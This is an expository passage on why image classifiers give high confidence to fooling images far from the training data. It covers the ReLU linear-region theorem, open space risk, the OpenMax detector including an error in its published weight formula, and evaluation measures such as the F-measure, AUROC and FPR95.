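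### A theorem for ReLU networks

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this intuition for a large family of networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given image, some units are on and the rest output zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the layers only multiply and add, so the whole network reduces to one formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$.

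Inputs that share such a formula form a linear region. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ lie on a straight line running outwards from the all-zero image.
2. The line can't leave a convex region and come back to it. With finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
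3. In that last region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class $l$ is

$$\alpha \, (v_{k^*} - v_l) \cdot x + (a_{k^*} - a_l)$$

4. This lead grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the softmax confidence in $k^*$ approaches 1.

With two classes, a lead of 1 point gives 73% confidence. If the lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$, multiplying the input by 5 gives 99.3%, and multiplying it by 10 gives 99.995%.

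The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling. It requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical in any region, because the gap between the scores of two classes with identical rows would not grow. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. Dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax, a common way to moderate confidence, slows the growth in confidence but doesn't change its limit. The theorem guarantees high confidence in some class, but an attacker can't choose which one.

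*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the result to cases where only part of the input grows. For example, a network might predict the stage of the disease from a brain scan and a date, and the date can move far into the future while the scan stays the same. The fixed part then acts as a constant in the first layer, so the original proof applies to the part that grows.

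Networks with other kinds of units need separate treatment. A GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, levels off in one direction and keeps growing in the other. But when Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network in *Exactness at Inference*, its output kept growing in both directions.

Layer norm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, limits the growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single layer norm keeps a network's expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. Their proof is for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, which isn't how people usually train classifiers. In small experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs also levelled off with a layer norm and kept growing without one.

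Unlimited growth in a classifier's scores can cause overconfidence, but fooling images can also get high confidence when the scores are bounded. ViT-B/16 uses layer norm throughout, which bounds its scores, and SPOOF still fooled it for all 1,000 classes. With that many classes, a score that leads each of the others by 11.5 points is enough for 99% confidence.

Classifiers can be built to behave better far from the data. Hein and colleagues prove that an RBF network's probability for each of $K$ classes approaches $1/K$ as the input moves away from the network's stored points. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deep RBF networks, but every version non-linear enough to resist adversarial changes fitted the training data poorly. One can also fit a probability density to a ReLU network's features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) uses the same argument about linear regions to show that, under mild conditions,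 such a density falls to zero far from the data.

### Images with a limited pixel range

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. To test how much this maximum matters, they multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

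They then set every value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Confidence stayed above 95% for 98.7% of the images on MNIST and at least 99.8% on the other three datasets. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the colour values end up at their maximum, so a typical CIFAR-10 image from this test is mostly white with scattered darker or coloured specks. These images are valid, but the proof no longer applies to them, so the evidence that they receive high confidence is experimental.

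The theorems of Kumano and colleagues cover sparse fooling images, in which $k$ pixels are altered and pixel values are limited. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes and greyscale pixels from 0 to $R$. Let $\delta_i$ be the target class's weight for pixel $i$ minus the other class's weight. The classifier has confidence of at least $M$ in the target class if that class's score exceeds the other's by at least $\ln \frac{M}{1-M}$.

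On a black background, only the altered pixels contribute to the lead, so the best choice is to turn the $k$ pixels with the largest positive $\delta_i$ white. A suitable image exists if

$$\ln \frac{M}{1-M} \le R \sum_{i \in I} \delta_i$$

where $I$ is the set of those $k$ pixels. For 90% confidence, the left side is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With $R = 255$, the chosen differences need to add up to only 0.0086. Five pixels with a difference of 0.002 each would supply a lead of 2.55 points, which gives 93%. Going from 90% to 99.99% takes a lead only about four times as large, because the left side grows with the logarithm.

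On a white background, the attacker instead blackens the $k$ pixels that count most against the target. Kumano and colleagues use white when the differences $\delta_i$ have a positive sum and black otherwise. The resulting condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the other background sometimes works better, although they call it necessary too. With three pixels and differences of 1, −0.45 and −0.45, their rule gives a white background, where blackening one pixel produces a lead of $0.55R$, while whitening one pixel on a black background produces a lead of $R$. Sparse fooling images are therefore easier to find than the theorem implies.

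Kumano and colleagues argue that nearly every linear classifier meets the condition, because classifying real images well requires clearly different weights for the two classes. This is plausible but not proved. The number 255 also depends on the pixel units, since rescaling pixels to run from 0 to 1 makes the same classifier's weights 255 times larger. The important quantity is the share of the total response that a few pixels control. A classifier that spreads its weights evenly over thousands of pixels could resist a five-pixel image but still fail on one with 500 altered pixels.

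They also prove sufficient conditions for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and for a kernel method, which compares products of pairs of pixels. For the hidden-layer network, they add pixels one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the lead most. They compare how the lead grows with $k$ in the three cases and conclude that complex models are more vulnerable. The comparison is only suggestive because it assumes that all the relevant weights are positive, which is seldom true of trained networks.

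All three theorems involve two classes, whereas on ImageNet one class must outscore 999 others. Kumano and colleagues have experiments but no proof for deep networks. The theorems still show that a limited pixel range gives no general protection, even in models simple enough to analyse completely.

### Open space risk

A detector that avoids these problems has to limit how much of the space it accepts. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, made this idea precise. They call the region far from all known examples open space, and argue that there is no good basis there for assigning any known class. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where a classifier accepts an input as a given class and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk of $f$ is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space:

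$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $S$ is a large ball around all the training examples of the class, and $O$ is the part of $S$ that counts as open space.

A one-dimensional case shows how large this risk can be. Suppose the examples of a class fill the interval from 0 to 1, anything within 1 of an example counts as near, and $S$ runs from −100 to 100. A classifier that accepts everything above 0 accepts a length of 100, of which 98 is open space, so its risk is 0.98. A classifier that accepts only the interval from −1 to 2 has a risk of zero. Linear classifiers are like the first one, because they accept everything on one side of a boundary between classes.

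Minimising open space risk alone would produce a useless detector, because accepting only near-copies of the training images keeps the risk at zero. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum of open space risk and errors on the training data. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition*, prove that if a score always falls with distance from known examples, applying a threshold to it can reduce open space risk to any level. They warn that a detector using the zero-risk threshold may recognise few or no new images of the known classes.

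High softmax confidence does not show that an input is familiar, even in a classifier based on distances. Take two classes with means at 0 and 2 on a line, and let each class's score be minus half the squared distance to its mean. An input at −1 gets 98% confidence for the nearer class. An input at −10 is much less like either class, but its confidence is practically 100% because the difference between its squared distances to the two means is larger. A detector that used the distance to the nearest mean instead of confidence would reject the second input first.

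The definition doesn't specify where to measure distance. In their OpenMax work, Bendale and Boult argue for measuring it in a network's feature space, because pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. But this weakens the guarantee, because their proof carries over from a transformed space to the original one only if the transformation is linear, and a deep network is not linear. An image can be very far from every photograph in pixel space and still be close to photographs in feature space.

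Kumano and colleagues compared VGG16's features for photographs and for black images with five altered pixels, plotting 50 of each for every CIFAR-10 class. In the second-to-last layer, the altered images lay close to photographs of the class the network assigned them. The researchers concluded that detectors based on features can't separate the two groups. The plot doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it reduces the features to two dimensions and could hide other differences between the groups.

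Detecting unfamiliar images requires some assumption about them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out a learning method that succeeds on every possible problem, to this kind of detection. Open space risk is based on the assumptions that unfamiliar images are far from familiar ones and that every part of open space matters equally. But an attacker doesn't sample open space evenly. Even if a detector accepts only a tiny fraction of it, that fraction may include fooling images, which a search with thousands of queries can find.

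## OpenMax: comparing the whole pattern of class scores

OpenMax rejects an image if its pattern of class scores is unusual for the class it appears to belong to. Bendale and Boult designed it to replace the softmax layer of a trained network without retraining the network or altering its other layers. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) describes it as the first deep-learning method for open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones. Bendale and Boult tested it on AlexNet with 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, 15 for each ImageNet class.

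The method treats the activation vector as a description of which classes an image resembles. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the scores for "hammerhead" and for other sharks and whales, which share many visual features with it, but barely changes the scores for birds or baseballs. Bendale and Boult assume that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern of scores. A search for a fooling image rewards only the probability of one class, so they expect the other 999 scores to form a pattern that real photographs of that class don't produce.

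Suppose a network has three classes, and a typical hammerhead photograph scores 12 for "hammerhead", 4 for "great white shark" and 2 for "baseball". A fooling image might score 12, −6 and −8. Its top score is the same, and its softmax confidence is even higher because its other two scores are lower, so it can be recognized as abnormal only from those two scores.

### Measuring how unusual a pattern is

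The first stage of OpenMax uses only training images that the network classifies correctly. If class $j$ has $n_j$ of them, its mean activation vector is

$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i=1}^{n_j} v(x_i)$$

where $v(x_i)$ is the activation vector of image $x_i$. In the documentation for their code, Bendale and Boult give the example of an ImageNet class with 1,300 training images, of which AlexNet classified 1,224 correctly. The software that ran AlexNet showed it ten different crops of each image, and OpenMax keeps a separate mean for each crop.

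The next step is to measure how far each of these images is from its class mean. Bendale and Boult used a weighted combination of two distances. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *C2T-OpenMax*, a recent method for identifying WiFi devices by their radio signals, write the combination as

$$d_j(x) = \frac{\lVert v(x) - \mu_j \rVert}{200} + \left(1 - \frac{v(x) \cdot \mu_j}{\lVert v(x) \rVert \, \lVert \mu_j \rVert}\right)$$

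The first term is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, scaled down. The second is the cosine distance, which depends only on the proportions between the scores. If the hammerhead mean is (12, 4, 2), the fooling image above has a distance of 0.07 + 0.48 = 0.55. An image with scores of 6, 2 and 1 has a distance of only 0.03, because its scores are in the same proportions as the hammerhead mean, even though each is half as high.

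Cosine distance ignores the overall size of the scores. Scores of 1,200, 400 and 200 have the same proportions as the mean, so their cosine distance from it is zero. Bendale and Boult include the Euclidean part so that the total distance grows in every direction away from the mean.

A detector also needs a rule for when a distance is too large. Bendale and Boult had earlier used one maximum distance for all classes, which was workable because they first normalised the features. AlexNet's class scores are less uniform, so OpenMax fits a separate curve to the largest distances for each class. Bendale and Boult set the number of distances in each fit, called the tail size, to 20. For the class with 1,224 correctly classified images, those 20 are the most distant 1.6%.

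The choice of curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. As Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, explain, if the largest of many independent values settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of only three families. One of them is the Weibull family, which OpenMax uses. The curve for class $j$ is

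$$F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d - \tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right]$$

for distances above $\tau_j$, and zero below. The parameter $\tau_j$ sets where the curve starts, $\lambda_j$ how far it stretches and $\kappa_j$ its shape. With values of 0.2, 0.1 and 2, a distance of 0.25 gives 22%, 0.3 gives 63% and 0.4 gives 98%. The fooling image at 0.55 gets practically 100%, and the fainter but well-proportioned image at 0.03 gets zero.

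OpenMax uses $F_j$ as the probability that an image is an outlier for class $j$. This differs from the probability that the image is unknown, which also depends on how often unknown images occur. OpenMax fits the curve using only known images, so it treats any distance larger than nearly all of theirs as suspicious, whatever the cause.

Twenty distances are not many to fit a curve to. Lyu and colleagues warn that when data are limited, the largest distances may misrepresent the class and make the fit inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues argue that examples classified correctly but with low confidence can pull the mean away from the typical pattern and stretch the tail, which makes the detector accept too many images. They therefore keep only correctly classified examples with more than 80% confidence and fit the curve to the largest 5% of distances.

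Implementations of OpenMax also differ, so two papers that report results for it may have tested somewhat different detectors. Bendale and Boult note that LibMR, the library they used for the fit, works slightly differently from other packages. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, the default tail size is 25 instead of 20.

### Moving part of the score to "unknown"

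The second stage processes a new image as follows:

1. Rank the class scores and select the $\alpha$ highest. Bendale and Boult used $\alpha = 10$.
2. For each selected class, measure the distance from the image's activation vector to the class mean and look up the outlier probability.
3. Multiply the class's score by a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1, which is lower when the outlier probability is higher.
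4. Add up everything removed in this way and make the total the score of a new "unknown" class:

$$\hat{v}_0 = \sum_i v_i \, (1 - \omega_i)$$

5. Apply softmax to the revised scores, including the new one.
6. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

For AlexNet, steps 1 to 5 run separately on each of the ten crops. OpenMax then averages each of the 1,001 resulting probabilities across the crops before the decision in step 6.

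The threshold in step 6 catches some images that the distance test misses. If an object is small, or belongs to an unknown class similar to a known one, its activation vector may resemble the mean but have low scores overall. OpenMax may then leave the scores almost unchanged, so the low final probability is the only reason to reject the image.

Bendale and Boult recommend choosing $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ and the tail size by trying combinations on training images and a sample of open-set images. They didn't use fooling images to choose the threshold, which makes their test on fooling images more convincing. Although the network doesn't have to be retrained, anyone following this procedure still needs some images from classes it wasn't trained on.

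### An error in the printed formula

The paper gives the weight for the class ranked $i$ as

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} \, \exp\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert x - \tau_i \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right]$$

This formula reverses the intended effect of distance. The exponential is close to 1 for a small distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, so a typical photograph would lose most of its top score and an extreme outlier would keep nearly all of it. The formula also uses the curve's starting point $\tau_i$ where it should use the class mean.

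The text accompanying the formula describes the intended calculation correctly. It bases rejection on $F_i$, the cumulative Weibull probability of the distance between the image and the class mean. This probability rises with distance, but the exponential in the formula is $1 - F_i$. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) also describes the calculation using the cumulative probability.

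The code follows the text. In a GitHub discussion about a version of it for the Keras library, users quote the line that revises a score. It multiplies the score by 1 minus the product of the outlier probability and a factor for the class's rank. The form that works is therefore

$$\omega_i = 1 - r_i \, F_i(d_i), \qquad r_i = \frac{\alpha + 1 - i}{\alpha}$$

The rank factor $r_i$ also differs from the printed version. With $\alpha = 10$, the printed factor is 0.9 for the top class and 0 for the tenth. With $\alpha = 1$, the printed factor is 0 even for the top class, so OpenMax would never revise anything. Counting ranks from 0 instead of 1, as programmers often do, gives the version above, where the top class has a factor of 1.

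The error also appears in Bendale and Boult's published conference paper and has spread to later work. Mahdavi and Carvalho reproduce the weight formula with the same exponential. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) correctly defines the weight in terms of the cumulative probability, but then gives that probability as the exponential alone. Anyone who programs OpenMax from these formulas will get a detector that rejects typical photographs and accepts outliers.

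The mistake is probably only in the write-up, because the printed formula would be unlikely to produce the results in the paper's main illustration. There, softmax gives one fooling image a probability of 1.00 for "baseball" and another a probability of 0.98 for "hammerhead", and OpenMax reduces both to 0.00. For real photographs of the same two classes, the probabilities change by no more than 0.01.

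### A worked example

Take an image with class scores of 12, 4 and 2, and let OpenMax revise only the top one. If the outlier probability is 0.9, the weight is 0.1. The top class keeps 1.2 points and the other 10.8 go to "unknown", whose new probability is

$$\frac{e^{10.8}}{e^{10.8} + e^{1.2} + e^{4} + e^{2}} \approx 99.9\%$$

If the outlier probability is only 0.02, the top class loses 0.24 points and still gets more than 99.9%. The table includes some values in between.

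| Outlier probability | Top class's score | "Unknown" score | Top class | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11.76 | 0.24 | 99.95% | below 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 88.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 8.0% | 88.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 10.8 | below 0.01% | 99.9% |

The decision changes quickly around 0.5 because softmax exaggerates differences between scores. With the rank factor still at 1, the printed formula would reverse the results. The image with an outlier probability of 0.9 would keep 10.8 points and pass with 99.9%, and the one with 0.02 would almost certainly count as unknown.

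Revising the top score can also change the order of the known classes. At an outlier probability of 0.9, the original top class drops to 1.2 points and falls below the class that started with 4. This doesn't affect the label here because "unknown" scores highest, but with a smaller revision the runner-up can become the final label.

When OpenMax revises several classes, it adds up the amounts it removes from their scores to get the score for "unknown". Suppose the top three scores are 12, 10 and 9, and the image is typical of the first class, with an outlier probability of 0.02, but not of the other two, with 0.9 each. With rank factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, OpenMax removes 0.24, 8.1 and 6.48. "Unknown" then scores 14.82, against 11.76 for the top class, and gets a probability of about 95%. OpenMax can thus reject an image that fits its top class well if other classes also score highly but have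 quite different means. Closely related classes should have similar means, so such a rejection is less likely for a photograph of a shark than for one with two unrelated objects.

Bendale and Boult show a case of the second kind, a training photograph that contains both an agama, a lizard, and a jeep. It is labeled "agama", but its activation vector is far from the agama mean. OpenMax rejected the photograph, and the highest-scoring known class was "jeep" at 0.26. When they cropped the photograph around each object, OpenMax accepted both crops, with scores of 0.32 for the jeep and 0.21 for the agama. The rejection was reasonable because no single label describes the whole photograph, but it would count as an error in a test where the correct answer is "agama".

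### What the theorem guarantees

Bendale and Boult's theorem states that, unlike softmax, OpenMax can limit open space risk, measured in the space of class scores, if the threshold for the probability of "unknown" is suitable. The argument, with the direction of the weight corrected, is as follows:

1. The outlier probability $F_i$ rises with distance from the class mean, so the weight $\omega_i$ falls in every direction away from it.
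2. A function that falls off like this is a compact abating probability, so a threshold on it limits open space risk.
3. An earlier theorem by Bendale and Boult extends this to weighted sums of such functions. They argue that it applies to OpenMax because its probabilities rise and fall with the weights.

The printed proof contains the same slip as the formula. In it, $1 - \omega_i$ falls with distance, but it must rise, because it is the share of the score that moves to "unknown".

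Step 3 also depends on the unstated condition that the leading scores are positive. Suppose an image has class scores of −10, −20 and −30, and is so far from the top class's mean that its outlier probability is 1. OpenMax moves the whole top score to "unknown", leaving the top class with 0 and "unknown" with −10. The top class then gets more than 99.99% of the probability, and OpenMax accepts the image. Moving farther out in the same direction raises that probability further. The highest of AlexNet's 1,000 scores is probably positive for almost any image, so this may seldom matter, but without that condition the theorem doesn't hold for every network.

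Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't limit which images OpenMax accepts. AlexNet has far more pixel values than scores, so almost any image can be changed slightly in more than 150,000 independent directions with practically no effect on any score. A small region of scores around a class mean can correspond to a huge variety of images, many unlike any photograph. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) makes the related objection that only a few shallow models make class membership fade in all directions away from the known data.

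An image whose scores match a class's mean activation vector will pass the distance test whatever it looks like. Bendale and Boult accept that such images could exist, but point out that an attacker would have to match the other 999 scores as well as the top one. This is less of an obstacle for an attacker who has the network's weights than for a search that uses only one class's probability, because gradient ascent can target a whole vector as easily as a single score. Kumano and colleagues' second method already does something similar by matching a sparse image's activations to those of a photograph. According to Mahdavi and Carvalho, OpenMax also isn't robust to sophisticated methods of constructing adversarial examples.

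### One mean per class and closely related classes

Bendale and Boult describe using a single mean per class as a first approximation. A baseball on a desk and a baseball leaving a pitcher's hand have different surroundings, so they may raise the scores of different related classes. The mean would then fall between the two patterns.

Distance from the class mean can mislead, as a one-dimensional example shows. If half of a class's photographs lie near −5 and the other half near 5, the mean is 0, where there are no photographs. Every training image is about 5 away from the mean, so by the fitted curve a distance of 5 is normal and an image at 0 is typical. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) gives a definition of open space as everything outside balls around the training examples. With balls of radius 1, most of the accepted interval from −5 to 5 is open space. A stricter threshold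 would shrink the interval from its ends, rejecting the real photographs before it rejected images in the empty middle.

Bendale and Boult suggest using several means per class as future work, but they also explain why one may be enough. A shark with its jaws open looks very different from the same shark in profile, but the related classes are other sharks in both cases. If the network recognises objects regardless of viewpoint, the class scores should vary much less than the pixels do. Mahdavi and Carvalho describe a later text classifier that averages the distances to several representative examples of each class. In the example above, with representatives at −5 and 5, that average is 5 at both representatives and everywhere between them, so it can't distinguish the points between them from the representatives themselves, whereas the distance to the nearest representative could.

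Ordinary training also does not specifically pull a class's examples toward their mean. Mahdavi and Carvalho point out that the network never uses OpenMax's distance during training, so that distance may not suit the space in which it is measured. Training rewards class scores only for separating the classes, so Yoshihashi and colleagues add features from which a second network can reconstruct the input. Zhang and colleagues keep the class scores but train the network with a penalty on the squared distance between each example's features and the centre of its class.

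Bendale and Boult also concede that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an image from an unknown class that closely resembles a known one. An unknown species of shark, for example, may produce nearly the same activation vector as a known species. Adversarial examples pose the same problem when the original and target classes are similar. OpenMax rejected a hammerhead photograph altered to pass as a scuba diver, giving "unknown" a probability of 0.49, but Bendale and Boult expect it to miss one altered to pass as a great white shark. They left adversarial examples out of their main tests because the result would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they chose.

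Fooling images may vary in the same way. A dog pattern tends to score highly for several breeds at once, so its activation vector could be closer to a real dog's than the baseball pattern's is to a real baseball's. The dog pattern would then be harder for OpenMax to reject, even if its softmax confidence were lower.

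## What happens to accuracy as the threshold moves

OpenMax applies its threshold last, after moving part of the score to "unknown". A higher threshold catches more fooling images but also rejects more real photographs. Bendale and Boult measured this trade-off on AlexNet with thresholds from 0 to 0.45 and compared OpenMax with a threshold on softmax confidence.

### The test on 80,000 images

The test set had three parts:

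- 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, all from the 1,000 classes AlexNet knows.
- 15,000 open-set photographs from about 360 categories that were in the 2010 ImageNet competition but not in the 2012 one.
- 15,000 fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues, some evolved and some made by gradient ascent.

Bendale and Boult summarised the results with the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. OpenMax scored 0.595. They report a gain of 4.3% over softmax with its best threshold (3,450 more images classified correctly) and 12.3% over AlexNet with no threshold (9,847 more). They also tried the 1-vs-set machine, an older linear method that accepts an input as a member of a class only if it lies between two parallel planes. Applied to AlexNet's class scores, it scored 0.407.

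The F-measure depends on three counts:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

In this test, true positives (TP) are validation photographs that the system labels correctly, and false positives (FP) are validation photographs that it labels wrongly. False negatives (FN) are fooling and open-set images that it accepts as a known class. Many authors would call these images false positives, but swapping the names FP and FN leaves $F$ unchanged.

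At a threshold of 0, softmax rejects nothing, so its F-measure follows from AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet labels 57.1% of the validation photographs correctly, which gives 28,550 true positives and 21,450 false positives. All 30,000 unknown images are false negatives:

$$F = \frac{2 \times 28{,}550}{2 \times 28{,}550 + 21{,}450 + 30{,}000} \approx 0.526$$

The 1-vs-set machine did worse than AlexNet with no detector, so beating it is weak evidence for OpenMax. A perfect detector, which rejected all 30,000 unknown images and no real ones, would score 0.727, because AlexNet would still mislabel 21,450 photographs. OpenMax covered about a third of the distance from 0.526, AlexNet's score with no detector, to 0.727.

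The reported percentages could be relative gains in F-measure or shares of the test set. The rise in F-measure from 0.526 to 0.595 is a relative gain of about 13%, close to the reported 12.3%. But 9,847 images are also 12.3% of the 80,000 in the test set, and 3,450 are 4.3%. The image counts are real counts only if the percentages are shares of the test set. Either way, F-measure rose by about 0.07, not 0.12.

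### What the F-measure leaves open

The F-measure depends heavily on the mix of test images. AlexNet without a threshold would score 0.61 if the 15,000 fooling images were the only unknowns, but 0.32 with 100,000 unknown images, even though it would classify each image the same way. An F-measure of 0.595 is therefore comparable only with results from the same mix.

In their definitions, Bendale and Boult also don't specify whether a real photograph that the detector rejects counts as an incorrect classification. Suppose a detector rejects 10,000 of the unknown images, along with 2,000 photographs that AlexNet labels correctly and 6,000 that it labels wrongly. Its F-measure is 0.55 if the rejected photographs count as errors and 0.60 if they are excluded. That difference is nearly as large as OpenMax's gain over AlexNet without a threshold.

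Rejected photographs probably count as errors. If they didn't, a detector could get a perfect score of 1 by accepting a single correctly labelled photograph and rejecting the other 79,999 images.

Reporting the best point on a curve is also too optimistic, because an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the test images. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, a 2022 paper on testing with unknown classes, objects that researchers often choose F-measure thresholds on the test set itself and report only the maximum. Bendale and Boult's 4.3% is at least a comparison with softmax at its own best threshold, so softmax had the same advantage.

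### Why detection accuracy alone misleads

Bendale and Boult also plotted detection accuracy, the percentage of fooling images or open-set images that each detector catches. A detector that rejects everything would score 100% on both groups. It would also get more of the 80,000 images right than AlexNet without a threshold, since it would reject all 30,000 unknowns and AlexNet labels only 28,550 photographs correctly. But its F-measure would be 0, because it would have no true positives. Bendale and Boult call such accuracy plots "often problematic" and use the F-measure to balance rejection against correct acceptance.

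Comparing two detectors at the same threshold is misleading too. Bendale and Boult note that at any fixed threshold OpenMax rejects more inputs than softmax does, so some of its lead on the fooling images may come from rejecting more inputs overall.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, show how arbitrary the threshold scale is. They squared one detector's confidence scores. A threshold of 0.25 on the squared scores accepts the same images as 0.5 on the originals, so the detector had not changed, but its curve of accuracy against threshold looked better. A fair comparison sets each detector's threshold so that they all accept the same share of real photographs.

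### Fooling images above 99%

A softmax threshold rejects an image only if the classifier's confidence is below the threshold. An image classified with 99% confidence therefore passes at every threshold up to 0.99, including the whole range from 0 to 0.45. In that range, softmax can catch only the fooling images on which the attack partly failed.

How many fooling images a threshold stops depends on how the images were made. Judging by the median confidences that Nguyen and colleagues reported, a threshold of 0.45 would stop more than half of the directly encoded images but fewer than half of the CPPN patterns. The gradient ascent images averaged at least 98.6% confidence, so the same threshold would stop at most about 2.5% of them. Bendale and Boult don't say how many of their 15,000 images came from each method, so their softmax curve can't be applied to any one kind of attack.

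Raising the softmax threshold to 0.99 would be expensive, since a threshold of 0.867 already rejects half of the photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly.

Even at a threshold of 0, OpenMax can reject an image that the classifier labels with 99% confidence, because it adjusts the probabilities before applying the threshold and rejects any image for which "unknown" is the most probable class.

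This works better for fooling images than for open-set photographs, which can closely resemble a known class. In an example from Bendale and Boult, AlexNet labels a subway train, which isn't one of the 1,000 classes, as a streetcar with a probability of 0.52. OpenMax keeps the label and raises its probability to 0.64.

### Changing the tail size

The tail size, the number of distances OpenMax uses to fit each class's outlier curve, affects rejection as much as the threshold does. With a larger tail, the fit includes more ordinary photographs, so the curve starts closer to the class mean and more images look like outliers. For the class with 1,224 correctly classified training images, increasing the tail size from 20 to 50 raises the share of those images used in the fit from 1.6% to 4.1%.

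In their supplement, Bendale and Boult plot detection accuracy and F-measure for tail sizes of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50, over thresholds from 0 to 0.45. Larger tails made OpenMax better at rejecting both fooling and open-set images, and it beat softmax at every tail size. But above 20 the F-measure fell because OpenMax also rejected more real photographs, so they chose 20. The labels on the F-measure axis run from about 0.53 to 0.60, so the differences between settings are only a few hundredths.

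The fooling images may have influenced the choice of tail size. According to the main paper, the tail size came from a small set of held-out data, and all tuning used non-test data. But the supplement supports the choice with curves computed on validation, open-set and fooling images together. If those curves influenced the choice, the reported result is slightly inflated.

The other settings mattered less. Revising fewer than ten of the top classes lowered OpenMax's F-measure, and revising more than ten barely raised it, probably because the lower-ranked classes have very small scores. Using cosine or Euclidean distance alone did slightly worse than combining them.

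OpenMax fails on some real photographs that AlexNet labels correctly with high confidence. AlexNet correctly labels one picture of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with a probability of 0.9991, but OpenMax rejects it as unknown. OpenMax also changes a correct label of "police van", with a probability of 0.65, to "ambulance", with a probability of 0.45. No adjustment of the final threshold would correct the mushroom error, because it occurs before OpenMax applies the threshold.

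*GHOST* (2025), a paper on another method for rejecting unknown images, reports that accuracy varies greatly from class to class as a detector rejects more unknowns. A detector with good average accuracy can therefore still often reject photographs from some classes.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95%

Later work usually reports measures that don't depend on a threshold chosen by the researcher. The most common is AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks fooling images above real ones. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), gives the formula with ties included:

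$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-})$$

Here $S^{+}$ is the suspicion score of an image the detector should reject, and $S^{-}$ is the score of one it should accept. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Squaring all the scores doesn't change AUROC, nor does adding more fooling images of the same kind to the test set.

The other standard measure is the false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95. In the survey's version, the researcher sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measures the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests on medical images, also fixes the acceptance rate for familiar images at 95%.

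Other papers use the same name for a different quantity. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the *unfamiliar* inputs, and so does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers detectors for systems trained by trial and error. The false-positive rate is then the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags.

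The two versions can give very different numbers. Suppose 90% of a set of fooling images have higher suspicion scores than any photograph, and the remaining 10% have the same scores as ordinary photographs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 |
| Fooling images accepted, when the detector accepts 95% of real ones | 9.5% |
| Real images rejected, when the detector catches 95% of fooling ones | 50% |

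To catch 95% of the fooling images, the detector has to catch half of the 10% that it scores like photographs, so it also rejects half of the photographs. No threshold avoids this, because the two groups' scores overlap completely. Li and colleagues call such errors irreducible, meaning that the score lacks the information needed to separate the images. AUROC is high in this example because most of the fooling images are easy to detect, but an attacker who can find the other 10% can use those alone.

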